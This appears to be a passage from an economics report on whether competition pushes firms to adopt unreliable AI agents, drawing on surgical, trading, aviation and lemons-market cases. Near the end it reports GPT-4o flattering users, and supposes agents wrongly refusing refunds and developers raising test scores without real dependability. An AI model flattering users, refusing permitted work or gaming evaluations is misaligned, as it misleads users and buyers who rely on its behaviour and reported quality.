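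The case shows how a whole profession can miss a failure. Ramirez explained that most earlier studies had measured blood loss, time in hospital and other results doctors see straight away. Few had set out to measure whether the cancer came back. Hospitals that adopted the new operation had also mostly stopped doing the old one, so researchers compared recent patients with patients from ten years before. The recent patients had smaller tumours, better scans and better follow-up treatment, so they should have done much better. Doctors were reassured when they did only as well as the earlier patients.

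A shop that handles refunds could make the same mistake. If it simplified its returns policy in the month it deployed an AI agent, the agent would get easier cases than the staff had, so it could match their old error rate despite being worse at the job.

A single hospital was unlikely to notice the problem. One that did ten of these operations a year would have had about one extra patient a year whose cancer returned or who died, possibly years after the operation.

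After the trial's results came out, most American surgeons went back to the older operation. Ferrero and colleagues report that the minimally invasive share of these operations in the US fell from 75.3% in 2017 to 11.4% in 2022. In Germany, 40% of gynaecological cancer centres were reluctant to switch at first. Buyers can therefore raise their standards again, even for a popular technology. But the trial took ten years to produce results, and the pressure to change came from researchers, not from patients going elsewhere. Surgeons also still knew how to do the older operation.

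### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had changed its order-routing software so that its customers could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which started on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out what went wrong in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

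1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and didn't retest the feature. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
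5. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server. Power Peg switched on and kept trading after the orders were complete.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg started there as well. Knight made 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

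Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that would stop the trading. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, and they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

The SEC blames missing controls and doesn't mention rivals or haste. Any role for competition has to be inferred from the dates. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before it began. Knight may have felt that it couldn't wait, because a broker that wasn't ready on the first day might have lost orders to one that was. There is no evidence that its managers reasoned this way, and Knight could have started work before the approval. The most serious errors were years old by the time of the approval. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to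 check new code on this system, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event.

Knight is therefore poor evidence that competition lowers firms' standards for deploying technology, but it does undercut the view that firms take care when they bear the losses from their own mistakes. Knight bore the loss from this mistake almost at once, and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year. The prospect of such a loss hadn't made it careful, because its reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

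Making a firm bear the whole loss from a mistake raises L in the threshold formula only for mistakes the firm has thought of. If a shop has never imagined its refund agent paying the same customer 10,000 times, it will leave that loss out of L, even if the shop would have to pay for it.

### Software in fashion

Firms can also adopt a technology because it makes them look modern. In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Ping Wang (2010) studied 109 large American companies and eight technologies that had been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and software for managing customer relationships. Wang measured how often the press mentioned each company alongside a fashionable technology and how much the company had budgeted for it, then compared both with what happened to the company afterwards.

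| | More press mentions alongside the technology | More investment in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation the next year | Higher | Higher |
| Chief executive's pay the next year | Higher | Higher, by about $45,000 per $1 million invested |
| Company's performance | No better or worse | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

Companies that the press mentioned in connection with a technology tended to have better reputations, even when they hadn't bought it. Chief executives' pay rose regardless of how their companies performed. Once press coverage of a technology had peaked, the technology no longer improved companies' reputations.

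These are correlations, and journalists may write more about companies that are already on the rise. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, because some of the figures can't hold for large investments. Wang reports a gain of 0.66 points in reputation, on a scale from 1 to 10, for each $1 million invested, so $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

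If Wang is right about executives' pay, a manager can have a lower bar than the firm. Suppose the manager of the refund shop gets a personal benefit, b, for each case the agent handles, whether or not it handles the case correctly. The manager's bar is then

r* = (L + w − b) / (v + L)

With the base-case values and a benefit worth $5 a case, the manager's bar is 0.85 and the shop's is still 0.90. Losing $5 a case to rivals would have the same effect, but this happens even without rivals. Wang measured press coverage and budgets, not what competitors were doing, so the study can't show whether companies invested because they feared falling behind.

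Some firms may adopt a technology without deciding how reliable it must be. Swanson and Ramiller (2004) call adoption mindless when a firm follows others without thinking about its own circumstances. Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, cites them among others for the claim that organisations fail to take a balanced view of risk and return when they assess fashionable technology. A shop that accepts an AI agent with 80% reliability because rivals are taking its customers has weighed the agent's mistakes against lost business. A shop that adopts mindlessly has never asked how reliable its agent is, and might deploy one at 95% or at 60%. Penalties for mistakes might sway the first shop but would have little effect on the second until it had to pay one.

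Still, the companies that invested were doing better than their peers by the third year, and most of the eight technologies became a normal part of their work. Following fashion cost them money at first but seems to have led them to useful software. Wang did not measure harm to customers.

### Hospitals that waited for electronic records

The same American hospitals that hurried to buy robots were slow to computerise patient records. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) reports that 48% of independent hospitals had electronic records in 2008, the year before Congress approved large subsidies, and 77% had them by 2011. The paper estimates that without the subsidies the share would have reached 67% by 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the subsidies mostly brought forward purchases hospitals would have made anyway.

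Hospitals had a good financial reason to wait. Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, found that electronic records raised costs at first. Costs fell after three years at hospitals with access to complementary resources, but hospitals in unfavourable conditions were still paying more after six. The medical benefits were also uncertain. Freedman, Lin and Prince write that research as a whole had not found strong evidence that patients did better, although *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes* found fewer deaths among some Medicare patients.

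Lin (2023), in *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, found that even in this slow market, one hospital's adoption encouraged its rivals to follow. Lin used statistical methods designed to remove the influence of anything that hospitals in the same area share, such as a wealthy population. Lin also estimated that a hospital's profit from adopting was 9.2% higher if it chose the dominant local supplier instead of a marginal one.

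That second result suggests that hospitals had reasons to adopt besides fear of each other. A records system may be worth more when neighbouring hospitals use the same one, since the hospitals can exchange records and hire staff who already know it. In the formula, this raises v, so a hospital could follow its neighbours and accept more errors without becoming more tolerant of risk.

Yanfei Wang's *Competition and Multilevel Technology Adoption* (2022) reached a rather different conclusion from data on the same technology. In Wang's model, competition leads a hospital to adopt early to get ahead of its rival, and in markets with only two hospitals this greatly discourages the other from adopting. Unlike Lin's main finding, Wang's depends on a model of how hospitals plan ahead, and it isn't clear which finding describes most markets better. Both found that hospitals took account of their rivals,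 but the result was nothing like the rush for robots.

Competition can also slow adoption by driving down prices. *Diffusing Innovations Under Market Competition* (Jin, Lien and Tao, 2025) examined drug-coated heart stents in the Taipei area and found that stronger competition reduced prices but weakened hospitals' incentive to adopt new technology. For the refund shop, a price war that cut the gain from each correct refund from $10 to $5 would raise the bar from 0.90 to about 0.95.

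### Why firms waited for some technologies and not others

| Technology | Did rivals drive adoption? | What adopters didn't know | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots | Probably in part | Long-term results for patients | Good value for kidney cancer, unclear for many other operations |
| Minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer | Not tested | Whether patients lived as long | Worse survival, then a return to open surgery |
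| Knight's trading code | No evidence | That old code was still live on one server | A loss of over $460 million |
| Fashionable software | Not tested | Whether it would pay | Lower performance at first, higher by the third year |
| Electronic records | In part | Whether savings would follow | Slow adoption, which subsidies sped up by about two years |

The most likely reason hospitals treated robots and records differently is that patients could see the robots. A man with prostate cancer might choose a hospital because it had a robot, but few people choose one for its records system. Hospitals therefore lost patients if they waited to buy a robot, whereas delaying a records system mostly saved them money. No study in either field tested this explanation directly, but it fits what Horn and colleagues found.

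By the same reasoning, pressure to accept unreliable AI should be strongest where customers notice the AI or its speed, as they do with instant refunds. A shop won't lose customers because a rival uses an AI agent to match invoices, unless the agent lowers the rival's costs enough for it to cut prices, so the shop can wait until such agents work reliably.

AI also resembles surgical robots in having many uses. Once a hospital owned a robot for one operation, its surgeons could try it on others. In 2019 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warned that surgeons were using robots for mastectomies and other cancer operations that it had not authorised, with little evidence that these uses were safe or effective. *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, based on hospitals in Michigan, found that surgeons could largely use robots at their own discretion.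 A shop can move a language model from drafting replies to paying refunds even more easily, because it doesn't need a new machine or months of practice, but the evidence that justified using the model for replies may not apply to refunds.

On the other hand, AI is much cheaper to try. A hospital that has spent $2 million on a robot has a strong reason to keep using it, whereas a shop can test an agent on a few hundred refunds and cancel it the following week. Cheap trials should make firms more careful, provided they keep the trials small. Knight's losses grew quickly because its software could repeat one error millions of times before anyone understood it, and an agent with access to a payment system could also repeat an error, though on a smaller scale.

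Firms that adopt AI could also keep using the old method on some cases for comparison, which would avoid the mistake that hid the cervical cancer results for so long. A shop with 1,000 refunds a month could give a random 5% of them to staff, or 600 a year. If staff got 5% of refunds wrong and the AI agent got 8% wrong, that sample would usually be enough to detect the difference. But if rivals pay refunds within seconds and each refund that staff handle costs the shop $20 in lost business, the comparison costs $12,000 a year. A manager worried about falling behind may see it as the easiest thing to cut.

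## Whether a lower bar among buyers changes what developers build

If fear of rivals leads shops to buy a refund agent that is right 85% of the time, its developer may still have good reason to improve it. Developers invest in reliability when the extra income covers the cost, and that income depends on how many buyers would switch to a better agent or pay more for it. A lower bar among buyers weakens market pressure for reliability only if it reduces what developers can earn from improving their agents.

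### What a developer gains from reliability

Suppose a developer charges every shop the same price and earns $10,000 a year from each one that buys its agent. Raising the agent's reliability from 85% to 90% would cost $200,000 a year. If 30 shops require a reliability between those figures before they buy, the improvement would bring in $300,000 a year, so the developer makes it. But if competition leads 20 of those shops to accept less than 85%, they buy the agent as it is. The improvement would then win only the other ten shops and bring in $100,000 a year, which doesn't cover its cost.

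That is how people who expect a race think the market check will fail. But a shop that would buy either agent still prefers the better one. Each extra percentage point of reliability turns one wrong refund in a hundred into a correct one, which earns the shop $10 and saves it $90, or $1 per case on average. What the shop would lose by waiting makes no difference to this. If shops know how reliable each agent is and the developer can charge accordingly, these are the highest prices per case that a shop would pay:

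| Shop's situation | Agent right 85% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time | Developer's gain from improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | Won't buy | $5 | $5 |
| Waiting costs $20 a case | $15 | $25 | $10 |
| Waiting costs $20 a case, and customers bear half the loss from mistakes | $21.75 | $27.25 | $5.50 |

Fear of rivals lets the developer sell the agent without improving it, but also doubles the developer's gain from improving it, because the shop will now pay for all ten points instead of only the five above its old bar. Passing losses on to customers is worse for reliability, since it nearly halves what the shop will pay for the improvement.

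All this assumes that a better agent is on sale. A shop that is losing $20 a case won't want to wait six months for one, and may find it hard to switch later. With 1,000 refunds a month, moving from 85% to 95% is worth $120,000 a year to the shop. If switching would cost $150,000 in new software and retraining, the shop may keep the agent it has. Developers then gain more from selling early than from selling a better agent later, which adds to the races among developers that Choi and colleagues describe.

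Firms seem to want the freedom to switch AI suppliers but are poorly prepared to do it. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, reports on a 2026 survey of more than 1,300 executives by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT company. Ninety percent said that being able to work with different models and suppliers mattered in their investment decisions, but only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan to keep operations running during a change of AI supplier. A company can switch without such a plan, though, and 46% already used open-source models for some tasks.

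### When strict customers protect everyone else

Some buyers will keep a high bar whatever their rivals do. Suppose five banks insist on 98% reliability, and each would bring the developer $1 million a year. If reaching 98% costs $3 million, the developer will do it for the banks alone. If it sells only one version, shops that would have settled for 70% get the 98% agent too. This is more likely with software, because a developer can pay for an improvement once and copy it at almost no cost.

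If reliability costs money on every case, the developer may prefer to sell the banks a separate, more reliable product. For example, the agent might do each task three times and compare the results, at an extra cost of $5. Raising reliability from 85% to 98% is worth $13 a case to a buyer that bears the whole $90 loss from each mistake, but only $3.64 to one that bears a fifth of it, so the first buyer pays for the extra checks and the second takes the cheaper version. A developer may also keep the better version from ordinary customers even when it costs nothing extra to provide, because banks would stop paying a premium if the standard version were just as good.

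Even if shops and banks use the same model, the banks' stricter demands may do little for the shops, because a model can be reliable at one task and not at another. Pressure from banks could reduce errors in reading loan documents while the shop's agent goes on mishandling gift cards. Banks may also reach 98% by adding their own reviewers and limits, in which case the developer has built nothing the shops can use. Strict customers help others most when they push a developer to improve something that many tasks need, such as recognising doubtful cases.

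### The Boeing 737 MAX

Demanding customers can also make a product less safe if they demand something other than safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the wish to spare airlines the cost of training affected an aircraft model that later crashed twice.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines sat further forward and higher, which could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres and risk a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, using a reading from one sensor at a time.

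Airlines had good reason to want their 737 pilots to move to the new model, the MAX, without simulator training, because sessions cost money and there were few simulators. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the old and new models interchangeably, and would cover extra training costs if the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required simulator sessions. The committee estimates that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, although that figure appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy.

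Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective, and this influenced what it disclosed. According to the summary of a 2013 staff meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. In March 2016, hours after managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more control over the aircraft, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Its officials who decided on training didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

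The objective also affected what Boeing built. Boeing left out a backup airspeed system, partly because of the cost and partly because the FAA might have required simulator training for it. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines about the test. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

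In June 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 persuaded an airline not to require simulator training, writing that there was "absolutely no reason" to do so. The same week, the pilot complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator.

Boeing's managers told the committee that they had kept the two models alike for safety, since a pilot might fly both on the same day. That is a sensible reason for the similarity, but it doesn't explain why staff wanted to avoid emphasising that MCAS was new. Boeing also says it repeatedly told regulators and airlines about MCAS by name. Democratic staff wrote the report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The contract terms and emails are solid evidence whatever the staff's politics, but the conclusion that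 training costs did more damage than any other objective is more open to dispute.

The Southwest terms that the committee describes concerned the cost of training, not how safe the aircraft had to be. Buyers can therefore weaken a seller's attention to safety without lowering their own bar, if they press hard on cost and can't see what the seller gives up. The bargain was also bad for Boeing. The committee cites a January 2020 Guardian report that put the cost of the crashes to Boeing at $19 billion, almost 50 times its exposure to Southwest. That month Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

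### How far AI agents resemble aircraft

An AI developer could face a similar temptation over human review. The refund shop's reviewer costs $2 a case, so a developer might promise that its agent needs no reviewer and offer to return the shop's fees if it turns out to need one. An engineer who then found a fault in how the agent handles gift cards would know that reporting it could cost the company money. The developer would also know more about its own tests than the shop would, as Boeing knew more than the airlines.

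The comparison is weakest on regulation. The FAA had to approve the aircraft and decide how much training pilots needed, and much of Boeing's effort went into influencing that decision. No agency has to approve a refund agent before a shop can use it, so its developer has less reason to hide faults from officials. But no agency can order every shop to stop using the agent either, as the FAA did with airlines when it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Each shop would have to discover the fault and switch off its own agent.

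AI buyers are in some ways better placed than airlines, which keep aircraft for decades and have few manufacturers to choose from. Agents are cheap to try, and a shop may be able to change models within weeks. But two crashes in five months made the fault in MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, impossible to ignore, while an agent could wrongly refuse refunds for years before anyone complained to its developer.

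### Buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad

Airlines knew too little about MCAS to reward Boeing for a safer version. When sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't, economists call it a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose an agent that is right 95% of the time costs its developer $4 a case to provide, and one that is right 85% of the time costs $1. A shop with nothing to lose by waiting would pay up to $5 a case for the 95% agent and refuse the 85% one. If the shop can't tell them apart and believes one in five is the 85% kind, it will pay at most $3 for either. That doesn't cover the cost of the 95% agent, so developers stop selling it. Once shops realise that only 85% agents are left, they stop buying.

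If waiting costs the shop $20 a case, it will pay up to $23 for an agent from the same mix, so both kinds sell. But a developer can save $3 a case by supplying the 85% agent at the same price. Even if every developer does this, shops will still pay up to $15. Fear of rivals therefore keeps the market from collapsing, but developers end up selling only the unreliable agent.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave when they can't tell which AI systems are good. They recruited 330 people online to judge 30 cases each: whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each case, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones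 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

People who knew nothing about the systems delegated too little when bad ones were rare and too much when they were common. Learning whether each answer was correct taught them little about how many systems were bad. Other groups saw an accuracy score for each system. A third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones. The scores didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems.

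| Bad systems out of ten | Share of high-scoring systems that were good | Extra correct answers per ten cases when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

When nine systems in ten were bad, people in these groups still delegated about a third of their cases, though they would have earned more on average by delegating none. A final group faced the same nine bad systems but had enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of cases, even though Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Buyers may therefore refuse reliable AI as well as accept unreliable AI.

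People in the experiment had no rivals, so they overused bad systems because of misjudgment rather than competitive pressure. In a real market, the developers of those systems would have kept making sales. Test scores would have moved some of those sales to developers of good systems, giving developers a reason to improve. But bad systems that scored well would also have won sales, so a developer might gain as much from raising its score on a standard test as from making its system dependable in use. Buyers may not be able to tell from a system's reliability on business tasks whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, so they may be unable to reward developers for avoiding that problem.

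Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and had no real sellers, so the experiment can't show how developers would respond. A firm can also test an AI system for longer than someone answering questions online can, and few products on sale are wrong 85% of the time.

### What buyers ask for and how developers respond

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. The executives in the TCS survey gave security, risk management and governance more weight than cost and speed when choosing AI. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools. Deloitte (2026) found that 77% of companies considered where AI was developed to be a key factor in choosing new technology.

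If buyers act on these answers, developers have good reason to make their products secure. But the answers don't show how many buyers would switch to an agent that makes fewer mistakes, or pay more for one. A developer could satisfy all of these customers by tightening access controls and opening an office in the right country, without reducing the agent's error rate.

Developers' warnings to investors, like those in Anthropic's prospectus, are also weak evidence. OpenAI's response to complaints in April 2025 is stronger evidence. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that people in small trials before the release had seemed to like the update. Complaints can therefore make a developer act quickly even when its own measures of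 customer satisfaction did not reveal a problem. But anyone who opened ChatGPT could see this fault, and thousands of people could complain about it at once. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses one refund in ten would first have to notice, then establish that the model was to blame and not its own refund policy. Even then, the developer might do little unless the shop was as important a customer as Southwest was to Boeing.
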